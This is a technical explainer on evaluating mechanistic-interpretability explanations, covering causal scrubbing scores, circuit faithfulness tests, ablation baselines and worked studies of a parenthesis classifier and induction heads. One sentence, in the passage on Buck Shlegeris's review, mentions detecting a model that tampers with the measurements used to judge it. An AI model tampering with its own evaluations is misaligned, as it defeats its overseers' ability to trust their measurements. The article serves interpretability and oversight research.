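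Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A circuit passes when the data don't show a difference or a relation, which can also happen because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real defect. The dataset for the induction circuit had only 40 sequences, so the circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the sample was small. The equivalence test can also miss errors that cancel. In the digit network with the wrong threshold, the scrubbed model does better than the original on 3.8% of inputs and worse on another 3.8%, which is an even split if the tester ignores ties.

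The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. For sufficiency, the circuit should match the full model's scores more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 5%, it has to beat at least 96 of them. For partial necessity, removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random one. Shi and colleagues build their random circuits from complete paths from input to output, which makes them a fairer control than the unconnected edges in Bayat Makou and colleagues' word-frequency study.

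The sufficiency results were much better than those of the ideal tests. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the model, and the other two were significantly more faithful than random circuits 30% as large. A large random circuit can still lack an essential edge, so these results show that the circuits contain important edges, but not that they contain all of them or only those. About half of the edges in the circuit for later years, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

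Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the researchers set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, particularly when the replacement activations come from matched corrupted prompts.

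### Variation between samples of data

These error bars and tests treat the explanation as fixed, but a search algorithm may find a different circuit in each sample of data, as ACDC did in the word-frequency study. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined this with the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing examples from the original one with replacement. The overlap between the resulting circuits' edges averaged 0.561 over several models and tasks, which is low considering that the datasets share many examples. These circuits also had the highest average error in reproducing the model's behaviour. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than the bootstrap did.

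Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the variation to the search algorithm, and their own algorithm, CEAP, substantially reduces this part. Variation between differently worded prompts is harder to remove because the model tends to use different circuits for different templates, which more data would not change. They also found that circuits with good average scores can score very badly on individual inputs. They consider this largely harmless because the extreme values often come from how the score is defined, not from a defect in the circuit.

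*Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to prevent some of this instability by guaranteeing that a circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. Without such a guarantee, a score's error bars should cover variation across repeated searches as well as repeated swaps, or the score will look more certain than it is.

### What a score of 80% means

An explanation that fails completely on some inputs can have the same loss recovered as one that is slightly inaccurate on every input. In the digit example with shuffled labels as the baseline, a loss recovered of 80% corresponds to an average loss of 0.257. The scrubbed model could reach this loss by answering as confidently as before but getting 5.4% of inputs wrong, or by assigning a probability of 77% to the correct answer on every input. The 80% is not the share of the network that the researcher understands, or the share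 of inputs on which the explanation is right.

The remaining 20% is also hard to interpret. It may consist of many small details, or of one mechanism that matters on a few rare inputs. An explanation that omits such a mechanism can still serve as a rough description of typical behaviour, but it isn't adequate for finding dangerous behaviour. A high score may also only mean that the hypothesis is unspecific.

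A few months after Redwood Research published its main post on causal scrubbing, a co-author wrote in the comments that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret these numbers. The experiments gave results "like 20% and 50%", and he could not tell whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With the actual scores, he thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for AI alignment work or so incomplete that they were useless.

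He proposed validating explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations, but would judge the project by how well it did on the practical task. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but evaluate them largely on whether they write well.

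Such a test gives the missing 20% a concrete meaning by showing whether the omission stops the explanation from being useful for a particular task. The result applies only to that task, since an explanation that helps someone construct adversarial inputs may still omit a mechanism that matters for another purpose.

In his later review of the work, Buck Shlegeris still considered the causal scrubbing metric the most reasonable one "by a pretty large margin", but measuring faithfulness had become less important to him because he no longer expected anyone to produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. He recommended that researchers who use a model's internals instead measure their performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it.

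## Two published tests from start to finish

In 2022, Redwood Research also published two studies that apply causal scrubbing to trained networks. One tests the explanation of the three-layer parenthesis classifier, and the other tests an explanation of induction in a two-layer language model. Both networks are tiny, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. In each study, the researchers started with an explanation they already found plausible, scored it, and revised it several times.

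### How the parenthesis classifier seems to work

The classifier has two attention heads in each of its three layers and reads strings of up to 40 parentheses. Each position can attend to all the others, including later ones. Position 0 holds a start-of-string token, and the network computes its answer from the vector at that position. The training data included some strings that other models had misclassified, but Chan and colleagues ran their tests only on random strings, 26% of which are balanced. The classifier is right on 99.99% of the random strings and has a loss of 0.0003 on them.

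Earlier work by the same team suggested that the network reads each string from right to left. At every position i it computes p_i, the share of opening parentheses among the characters from i to the end. It then applies two tests:

- Count test: p_1 is exactly 1/2, so the whole string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Horizon test: p_i is at most 1/2 at every position. A larger share means that some opening parenthesis has no partner to its right. (This is the check on nesting depth from the first section, done from the other end.)

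A balanced string passes both tests. Four short strings show how the results can combine.

| String | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
|)( | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | pass | fail |
| )(() | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | pass | fail |
|)) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | pass |

According to the explanation, head 0.0 computes the shares. At a position with an opening parenthesis, it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones. Each opening parenthesis it attends to contributes a vector h_open, and each closing one a vector h_close, so its output at position i is about

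p_i h_open + (1 − p_i) h_close.

The two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The output is therefore close to

φ(p_i) = (2p_i − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2,

which always lies along the same line. It points one way if most of the remaining parentheses are opening ones and the other way if most are closing ones.

The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 then turn these shares into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0, and head 2.1 collects the results of the horizon test from all positions.

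The team knew before the first swap that this explanation was incomplete. They had measured how strongly heads 2.0 and 2.1 push the final answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced" on individual strings. According to the explanation, head 2.0 should push towards "balanced" on strings that pass the count test but fail the horizon test, but it pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of them.

### Swapping the outputs of three heads

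Experiment 1a makes a claim about the last step only. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 supply the result of the count test, head 2.1 supplies the result of the horizon test, and nothing else that feeds directly into the last step matters. Suppose the reference string is "(())", which passes both tests. One run might then use these sources:

| What reaches the last step | What its source must share with "(())" | Possible source |
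|---|---|---|
| Output of head 1.0 | Passes the count test |() |
| Output of head 2.0 | Passes the count test | )(() |
| Output of head 2.1 | Passes the horizon test |)) |
| Everything else, from one string | Nothing | ))(( |

Only one of the four sources is balanced. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced", because each of the three heads ran on a string that gives the right result for that head's test.

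The study tested each hypothesis with 2,000 runs of this kind. Here 0% is the unmodified network's loss on shuffled labels, which is 4.30. The loss is this high because the network is extremely confident. About 39% of its answers disagree with the shuffled labels, and each disagreement has a loss of about 11, which means the network gave the shuffled label a probability of less than 1 in 50,000.

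| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 give the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but the count test also requires an opening parenthesis at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | As 1b, with the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | As 2a, with φ as the prediction of head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
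| 3a | As 1b, with the input to head 2.1 split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with adjusted shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3d | As 3a, with each position's input split into two terms | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 3c | As 3a, with each position's input split into four terms | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The scrubbed model in experiment 1a classifies too many strings as unbalanced. Its loss is 1.31 on balanced strings and only 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The source ")(()" in the example shows one reason. The hypothesis permits it because it has equal counts of opening and closing parentheses, but it starts with a closing one. Earlier measurements had shown that head 2.0 pushes the output towards "unbalanced" on such strings.

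Experiment 1b therefore adds the starting parenthesis to the count test. When the reference string is balanced, heads 1.0 and 2.0 can no longer receive activations from strings like ")(()", and the loss on balanced strings falls to 0.65. When the reference string fails the count test, the heads can now receive activations from those strings. This could have raised the loss if those strings gave weaker evidence of imbalance than others, but the loss on unbalanced strings also falls, to 0.18.

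The extra condition is logically redundant. If a string starts with a closing parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, the rest of it has one more opening parenthesis than closing, so it fails the horizon test at position 2. An explanation that included only what a correct algorithm needs would have omitted the condition.

The 88% in experiment 1a gave no sign that a piece was missing, because the two versions of the count test usually agree. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for such problems by running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component receives swapped activations. A large difference in loss between the two suggests that the description of that component is wrong.

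### Where the count test comes from

Experiments 2a and 2b extend the explanation one step further back, to where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. The hypothesis in 2a is that each head depends on two things: whether the first parenthesis is an opening one, and the output of head 0.0 at position 1. These can come from different strings, so the string that supplies the first parenthesis might have unequal counts, as long as it starts with the right character. The score drops from 93% to 88%.

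To check whether head 0.0 matters here, the team repeated the experiment with that head's output taken from a random string. This recovered 84%, only four points less than the 88% recovered under the claim about head 0.0. The difference is statistically reliable, so the head does carry relevant information. However, the claim recovers less than half of the improvement available between this control and experiment 1b. The 88% looks much better than that because the rest of the network already accounts for most of the score.

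In experiment 2b, the researchers split head 0.0's output into the prediction φ(p) and the remaining error, and took the error from a random string. The score did not change, which supports the claim that the head encodes the share of opening parentheses along one direction. The result is not evidence that the head computes the right share for each string, because a mistake there would already have lowered the score in experiment 2a.

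One path that these experiments treat as unimportant probably matters. The team had initial evidence that head 1.1 detects some failures of the horizon test and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 can read it. That would explain why head 2.0 responded to strings that fail only the horizon test.

### Splitting head 2.1 by position

In experiment 1b, all of head 2.1's activation comes from one string. Experiment 3a instead draws a separate string for each position that feeds into the head. The string for position 7, for example, must match on whether p_7 is at most 1/2 but may differ everywhere else. It must also be long enough to have a seventh parenthesis, because the team did not want to make claims about what happens when the end of a string appears in the wrong place.

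The researchers swapped one position at a time and looked at which sources produced high losses. They found that the end-of-string token also carries information about the last parenthesis. Adding this to the hypothesis lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

Even so, the score is only 77%. The loss on balanced strings rises to 3.61, while the overall average of 0.97 implies a loss of about 0.04 on unbalanced strings. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from balanced strings that the scrubbed model classifies as unbalanced.

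This happens because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position, so one false alarm is enough to change the answer. Suppose 2% of the sources that should signal "pass" signal "fail" instead. With one source, the chance of a false alarm is only 2%, but with 40 independent sources, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Drawing every position separately therefore turns a small inaccuracy in the description of each position into a large error.

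Experiment 3b corrects part of that inaccuracy. Head 0.0 pays most of its attention to later positions, but some also goes to earlier ones. If b is the attention to earlier positions, the number it computes at position q is closer to an adjusted share:

p_adj = b × p_prefix + (1 − b) × p_suffix,

where p_prefix is the share of opening parentheses before q and p_suffix the share from q onwards. The value of b depends on the position and the length of the string, and the team estimated it from the head's attention pattern.

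In the string "((((()", the characters from position 5 onward are "()", so the ordinary share is 1/2 and the horizon test passes at that position. The four earlier characters are all opening parentheses. If b is 0.2, the adjusted share is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which fails. In experiment 3a, this string could supply the activation at position 5 for a balanced reference string and trigger a false alarm. Experiment 3b forbids this swap, and the score rises to 84%. The improvement comes specifically from balanced strings.

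The interpretation still classifies every string correctly after this change. Using p_adj instead of the ordinary share sometimes changes the result of the comparison with 1/2, but only for strings that fail the count test, which are unbalanced anyway. If a string passes the count test, its overall share is 1/2, so whenever the suffix's share is above 1/2, the prefix's is below it. The overall share is a weighted average of the two, with the prefix weighted by its length. The estimated b is always smaller than that weight, so p_adj gives the suffix more weight than the overall share does. For strings that pass the count test, p_adj therefore exceeds 1/2 exactly when the suffix's share does.

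### Higher scores from separate draws

Experiments 3c and 3d make 3a more specific in another way. The input to head 2.1 at each position is the sum of five terms: the embedding, the outputs of attention layers 0 and 1, and the outputs of the MLPs in those layers. According to the explanation, only attention layer 0 and the two MLPs carry the result of the horizon test.

In 3d, those three terms come from one string with the same result at that position, and the other two terms come from a random string. In 3c, each of the three terms comes from its own matching string. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps and normally score lower, but here the score rose from 77% to 81% in 3d and 84% in 3c.

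The explanation had not become more accurate. When the terms come from different strings, the other terms partly offset a false alarm in one term.

Chan and colleagues do not accept these gains. A hypothesis that permits drawing the terms separately also permits drawing them together, which repeats experiment 3a and gives 77%. Anyone who had seen only the 84% would have overestimated the explanation.

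The choice between separate and joint draws also mattered across positions. In 3d, the experimenters drew the supposedly unimportant output of attention layer 1 separately for each position. When they took it from the same random string at all positions, the loss went up. If they had compared this joint version directly with 3a, they could not have separated the effect of calling the layer unimportant from the effect of drawing its output jointly. They report that the choice made very little difference in the other experiments.

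### The combined explanation

Experiment 4 combines the hypothesis about head 2.0 from 2b with the hypothesis about head 2.1 from 3b. The combined hypothesis scores 72%, down from 88% and 84% for the two separately.

The study notes that the loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the two separate losses, 0.53 and 0.68. But both already include the errors of experiment 1b, which has a loss of 0.30. The extra detail about head 2.0 adds 0.23 to that loss, and the detail about head 2.1 adds 0.38. If these additions were independent, the combined loss would be 0.91. The actual loss is about a third higher, so the errors make each other worse.

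A loss of 1.22 is also much higher than a constant guess would give. A model that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573. A team member pointed this out in a comment on the study and said the comparison should probably have been in the original table. All four versions of experiment 3 also do worse than the constant guess, and 2a and 2b do only slightly better.

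The team member still considered the explanation meaningful, because simply rescaling the scrubbed model's overconfident outputs should make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures support this, since the scrubbed model is right on 82% of strings and always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. If we kept the model's answers but assigned each a probability of 82%, the loss would be 0.47. Another commenter replied that the team should not expect anyone else to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

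### Induction in a two-layer language model

The second study examines a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Its heads are numbered the same way as the classifier's, but heads that share a number, such as 0.0, are unrelated.

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later continues with "Mrs. Durs". The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". An induction head in layer 1 should attend from the second "urs" to the first "ley" and predict "ley". It can find the first "ley" because a previous-token head in layer 0 has copied information about the first "urs" to that position.

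The researchers found the relevant heads by looking at attention patterns. Head 0.0 mostly attends to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 behave like induction heads.

They then selected texts on which induction was likely to help. For every pair of neighbouring tokens AB in a large collection of web text, they compared two ways of predicting B. The first used only how often B follows A in general. The second started from the same frequency and adjusted it using the earlier text. It added a constant β to the logit of B for every earlier A that was followed by B, and to the logit of "not B" for every other earlier A.

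Suppose B follows A 10% of the time in general, A has already occurred twice in this text and B followed it both times, and β is 1. The odds of B rise from 1/9 to e²/9, or about 0.82, so its probability rises to 45%.

The researchers listed each token A for which the second method had a clearly lower average loss, and they tested only predictions directly after a listed token. They did not check case by case whether induction helped, so the dataset still contains many predictions where induction is useless or misleading.

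On this dataset the model has a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads receive their activations from another text, the loss rises to 0.213. The study aims to explain this difference of 0.053. A score of 0% corresponds to a loss of 0.213, and 100% to a loss of 0.160. Each text gets all its replacements from the same other text in every experiment, which makes the differences between hypotheses less noisy.

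The averages may hide larger changes in individual predictions. In their later work on path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a model that fit the same description. They measured the average absolute change in loss per token, so that increases and decreases could not cancel out. By this measure, resampling the paths through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702. This figure is not directly comparable to 0.053, because the selection of text may differ.

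### Three claims about one attention head

The standard account makes these claims about an induction head's query, key and value:

- The query at the second "urs" comes only from that token's embedding.
- The key at the first "ley" comes only from the previous-token head, which always looks one position back.
- The value at the first "ley" comes only from that token's embedding.

To test the claim about the query, the researchers computed the query using the original text's embeddings but the output of attention layer 0 from the partner text, and left the keys and values unchanged. This recovered 51% of the loss. The same swap for the value recovered 90%.

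The claim about the key took more preparation to test. Replacing every layer-0 head except head 0.0 would show only that the induction heads rely on head 0.0, not that head 0.0 works by attending to the previous token. The researchers therefore also split head 0.0's output. They kept what it read from the previous position, but took its attention pattern and what it read from all other positions from the partner text. This recovered 79%.

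With all three swaps at once, the score was 35%. The team had described the experiment beforehand to some of the researchers who did the original work on induction heads, and their guesses were roughly right, so experts already knew that the standard account was incomplete.

### Refining the account of induction

The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times. For the three middle columns of the table, they restricted only one of the three inputs to the induction heads.

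| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All layer-0 heads contribute through their typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four layer-0 heads stay intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of those heads approximated in the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
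| 5. Unusual positions treated separately (appendix) | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounts for the fact that many layer-0 heads attend partly to the current token. These heads change the token's vector in a predictable way, and training can adapt the induction heads to the changed vector. An explanation that uses only the raw embedding leaves out this effect, so the refined hypothesis lets all layer-0 heads contribute what they read from the current token (or, for the key, from the previous one). Their attention patterns still come from the partner text, so the induction heads can't use the way those patterns depend on context.

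The second refinement lets queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. If a text contains XAB and later XA, two tokens match instead of one, and the induction heads may respond more strongly. In "Mrs. Durs", for example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name. The researchers tried different sets of positions, and this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

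The remaining problem was in the attention patterns. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In this model, position affects where a head attends but not the content it reads, so in layer 0 all the copies supply the same vector. The head's output is then the same as if it had attended only to the current token. But the copies are in different places in the partner text, so if a head puts 30% of its attention on the current token and 70% on earlier copies, the borrowed pattern sends that 70% to unrelated words.

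For the third refinement, the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head untouched in the queries and keys. This raised the score to 91%, but mostly because they were now claiming less. A hypothesis that keeps four heads intact doesn't explain what those heads do, and the researchers were not satisfied with it.

The fourth refinement fills part of that gap. It splits the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into what they would produce if they attended only to the current token, plus an error, and claims that the error doesn't matter. To test this, the error is taken from the partner text. The query still recovers 97%, almost as much as with the heads intact. The keys go back to the second refinement's version, which lowers recovery there by six points, and total recovery is 86%.

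The study's introduction gives the final result as 89%, although the last experiment in the main text recovers 86%. The higher figure comes from a fifth hypothesis in the appendix, which concerns the key. Head 0.0 does not always attend to the previous token, and behaves differently after a curly quotation mark or apostrophe, after "a" or "an", and at a full stop or the word "to". The fifth hypothesis divides positions into typical and atypical ones and takes the attention pattern from a text where the same position has the same type. The team calls this "clearly somewhat wrong", since a full stop and the word "a" affect the head differently. The hypothesis still adds three percentage points.

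The table also shows how small errors accumulate. In the fourth hypothesis, the three claims score 97%, 91% and 97% when tested separately, but 86% when tested together. The combined shortfall of 14 points is close to the sum of the separate shortfalls, which is 15. In the other refinements, the two figures are also within three points of each other. A researcher who tested only single paths might accept all three claims as nearly perfect and not notice that the full account misses a seventh of the effect. With ten such claims, the total shortfall could easily be half the effect.

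### Why 72% and 86% are not comparable

The scores use different baselines, so they don't show that the team understood induction better than the parenthesis classifier. For the classifier, 0% means that the network's answers have no relation to the strings, while for the language model it means that two of sixteen heads have the wrong activations and the other fourteen work normally.

Even the standard account of induction would score very well on the classifier's scale. It recovers only 35% of the 0.053 in loss that the induction heads account for, so its loss is about 0.194, or 0.034 above the original. If the language model had a loss of 8 on shuffled labels and that were the baseline, the same account would recover more than 99% of the loss.

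The hypotheses also differ in kind. The classifier hypotheses specify features, such as whether a string has equal counts, and the test swaps activations between strings that share those features. The induction hypotheses mostly specify which paths carry information, and the test always takes the important inputs from the original text. The same swaps would be allowed whether the query depended on a token's identity, its part of speech or its spelling. Rescaling the scores would therefore not be enough to rank the two explanations.

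## Testing a circuit by replacing everything outside it

Most research on circuits in language models uses a simpler test than causal scrubbing, similar to the one used for the induction hypotheses. The experimenter runs the network on a reference input, replaces the activations of everything outside the proposed circuit, and compares the output with that of the intact network. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a circuit faithful if ablating every edge outside it leaves the network's behaviour on the task unchanged. In their view, this property justifies studying the circuit instead of the whole network.

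The test checks which parts matter but not what they compute. In the digit example, causal scrubbing showed that a researcher had assigned the right computations to the wrong nodes. A circuit test would miss this mistake, because A and B keep their activations from the reference input however the researcher labels them, so accuracy stays at 100%. A circuit that omits an important part can still fail the test. If the circuit contains only A and D, accuracy falls to 80.8%, as it does under causal scrubbing.

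### Nodes, edges and paths

An experimenter can replace a node's activation for every later component that uses it, along an edge to only one of those components, or along a single path through the network.

Suppose two attention heads in a circuit, P and Q, both contribute directly to the answer, and a researcher claims that Q doesn't use P's output. A node test replaces neither head's output, so it can't show whether this claim is wrong. An edge test gives Q the output P produces on a source input, while the final step still receives P's real output. If Q relies on P, the network performs worse.

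To run an edge test, the experimenter computes the nodes in order, from the network's input to its output. Each node's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. If the edge from an earlier node is in the circuit, the experimenter adds that node's current output to the sum. Otherwise, the experimenter adds the output that node had on the source input.

Edges can still be too coarse to test some claims. If Q also sends its output to a later head, R, then replacing the edge from P to Q changes what Q sends to both R and the final step. A researcher who claims that P's information matters on only one of these routes needs two versions of Q, as in the treeified graph. This precision takes a lot of computation. If each layer counts as one node, a 24-layer transformer has 325 edges (including those from the input and to the output) and more than 16 million paths.

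The path patching method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tests claims about any set of paths. Wang and colleagues had used a simpler procedure with the same name to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. They replaced one connection between attention heads at a time and treated the MLPs along the way as part of the connection. ACDC automates this kind of search. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on each edge with the one from a corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge permanently.

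### Corrupting the rest or restoring the circuit

An experimenter can also start from a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the reference input. The experimenter chooses which prompt to run and which part to replace, so there are four possible tests.

| Network runs on | Experimenter replaces | Replacements come from | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | Everything outside the circuit | Corrupted prompt | Performance stays the same |
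| Corrupted prompt | The circuit | Reference input | Performance returns |
| Reference input | The circuit | Corrupted prompt | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted prompt | Everything outside the circuit | Reference input | Performance stays poor |

The first two tests both check whether the circuit is enough for the task, but the restoring test is easier to pass. Suppose a researcher claims that D alone is the circuit in the digit network. If the experimenter runs the network on another input and restores D's activation from the reference input, the answer is always right, because D's activation already contains what A and B computed on the reference input. If the experimenter instead runs the reference input and corrupts A, B and C, D receives their replaced outputs, and accuracy falls to 73.1%.

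The last two tests check whether the network can do the task without the circuit. They can understate a circuit's importance, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the damage.

### Choosing a replacement value

Besides activations from a single other input, researchers use as replacements the mean activation over a set of inputs, zero, or activations from a run in which they added random noise to the token embeddings. In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the network the lowest loss.

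Redwood Research gave three arguments against zero and mean ablation when it introduced causal scrubbing:

- They can give later parts of the network values that never occur in normal use.
- They can change the measured performance in unpredictable ways.
- They remove variation that the network may depend on, even if it doesn't matter which input produces which value.

An example illustrates the first and third arguments. Suppose a part outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next part computes f(a) = a². The result is always 1, so resampling the activation from another input correctly leaves it unchanged. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its mean, 0, and so gives 0. The network never produces this result, and the part wrongly looks important.

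The digit network illustrates the second argument. Suppose A and B each output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and D answers "true" if their sum is at least 0.5. A second version of the network uses a threshold of 0.7. The two versions give the same answer on every input, because the sum is always 0, 1 or 2. The experimenter tests the claim that B doesn't matter by replacing B's activation.

| B's activation replaced with | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Accuracy, threshold 0.7 |
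|---|---|---|
| Its value on a random input | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Its mean, 0.6 | 84% | 76% |
| Zero | 76% | 76% |
| The best constant | 84% | 84% |

If we replace B's output with its mean, the result depends on a threshold that has no effect in normal use. Replacing it with zero gives the same result for both versions, but only because B happens to use 0 for "no". If B used 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and D were adjusted to match, replacing B's output with zero would give 84%.

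The best constant can't give a higher average loss than zero or the mean on the data used to choose it, because both are constants. It also can't give a higher average loss than resampling from independent random inputs, because the loss from resampling is an average over many constants. Optimal ablation is therefore the most lenient of these tests. It measures how well the network can do when the replaced part carries no information about the current input.

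The main argument for using the mean is that another input's activation can add evidence for a wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all the model's activations with their means gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among the three sports. Replacing them with activations from a matched corrupted prompt gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport.

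This is partly due to the pairing. If the source athletes came equally from all three sports, regardless of the reference athlete, resampling would also give 33%. But matched corrupted prompts are common, and they require the circuit to outweigh evidence for the wrong answer as well as work without the rest of the network.

The two methods also average at different stages. In a comment on a post about *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, a reader described both as lower-compute approximations to the average output over all possible replacements. Mean ablation averages the activations before running the rest of the network once. Resampling runs the network on one real activation at a time, so averaging the outputs over many draws gives the desired average. In the example with a², the squares of +1 and −1 average 1, but the square of their average is 0.

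### The indirect-object circuit under different tests

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders identify six choices that every circuit test involves. They compare seven earlier studies and find that no two made the same choices.

| Choice | Options | Original test of the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
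| What to replace | Nodes, edges or paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Another input's activation, mean, zero or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a run on the reference input, or restore activations in a corrupted run | Corrupt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

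The original test measured the logit difference recovered, which here is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the test while keeping the circuit the same.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use activations from single corrupted prompts instead of the mean | Falls |
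| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Falls |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | Rises |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Rises |

The difference between resampling and the mean was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

The result for edges matters most, because Wang and colleagues had specified edges and token positions. Their node test kept connections that were not part of the circuit, such as those from heads that attend to the previous token to the heads that produce the final name. Removing these connections made the preference for the right name about one and a half times as strong as in the full model. The full model must therefore contain something that weakens this preference and that the circuit leaves out. A score of 150% is also further from 100% than the published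 87%.

The 87% also depended on a small sample. The researchers had computed the mean over prompts with three different names, and Miller and colleagues report in their post that a mean over about four such prompts reproduces the published figure. They suspect that a mean over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names, an effect that a larger sample would average out. A mean over a few prompts would then behave partly like resampling.

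Prompts in which the repeated name comes first, as in the sentence about John and Mary, scored higher than those in which it comes second. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The average was good, but individual prompts had large errors in both directions.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked directly for the inputs on which a circuit and its model disagree most. They used resampling and measured the disagreement by KL divergence. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for Python documentation both failed to match their models on some ordinary inputs from the original tasks, so the search did not need strange prompts to find failures.

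Miller and colleagues also tested the Python circuit, which is supposed to let a four-layer model name the next argument in a function's documentation. The original test replaced nodes' activations with those from other prompts and ignored token positions. The circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. When Miller and colleagues kept each head only at the positions specified by the circuit, the score fell sharply, which suggests that the model does important computation at other positions. When they replaced edges instead of nodes, the score was much higher with mean activations than with resampled ones. The same circuit could have looked much better or much worse in the original study if the test had been done differently.

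Resampling everything outside the circuit that recalls an athlete's sport lowered the accuracy to 0%, while using the mean instead gave a much higher score. This does not refute the original claim, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not a circuit that could do the whole task. Replacing that part with either resampled values or the mean destroyed the model's performance.

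### Different replacement values, different circuits

When different tests favour different circuits, trying them on a network whose workings are known might settle the matter. Miller and colleagues did this with two tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from code. One of them computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

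An attention head in this network receives input directly from the embeddings but uses only each token's position. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so resampling the edge from the embeddings to the head doesn't change them, and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positional information, and the network fails. Even knowing all of the code doesn't settle whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

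Conmy and colleagues had used these transformers to evaluate ACDC and two other search algorithms. They counted as correct the edges that the network needs under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resampling. Two of the algorithms also scored nodes, although the correct answer was a set of edges. None of the three fully recovered that set. After Miller and colleagues switched to the edges needed under resampling and adapted the two node-based algorithms to score edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

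Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts determines a correct circuit only if researchers also specify how they isolate the circuit. They recommend replacing edges if the circuit consists of edges, and distinguishing between token positions if the circuit does. The right replacement value depends on the question. For the indirect-object circuit, they suggest using zero if a researcher wants to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and the mean if the researcher takes that decision as given.

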